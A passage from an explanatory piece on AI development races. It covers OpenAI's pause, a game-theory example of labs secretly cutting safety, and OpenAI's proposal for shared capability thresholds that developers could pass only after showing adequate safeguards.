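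The pause also does not show what a champion would have done. Without rivals, OpenAI might have paused for months. But it might also have answered to a president who did not want development slowed, and had less reason to reassure customers who had no alternative.

OpenAI did not conclude that there should be only one developer. Sam Altman had told staff that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui noted that agreement could be hard to reach. The worked example shows why. If both teams promise complete safety, either can raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.54 by secretly dropping to 0.9. Such a promise therefore needs to be backed by inspection and a penalty for breaking it.

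OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". It proposes common capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that its own pause set it back against competitors, and that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal would deal with that problem while keeping several companies, but OpenAI has not yet set the first threshold or explained how a developer would pass the check.
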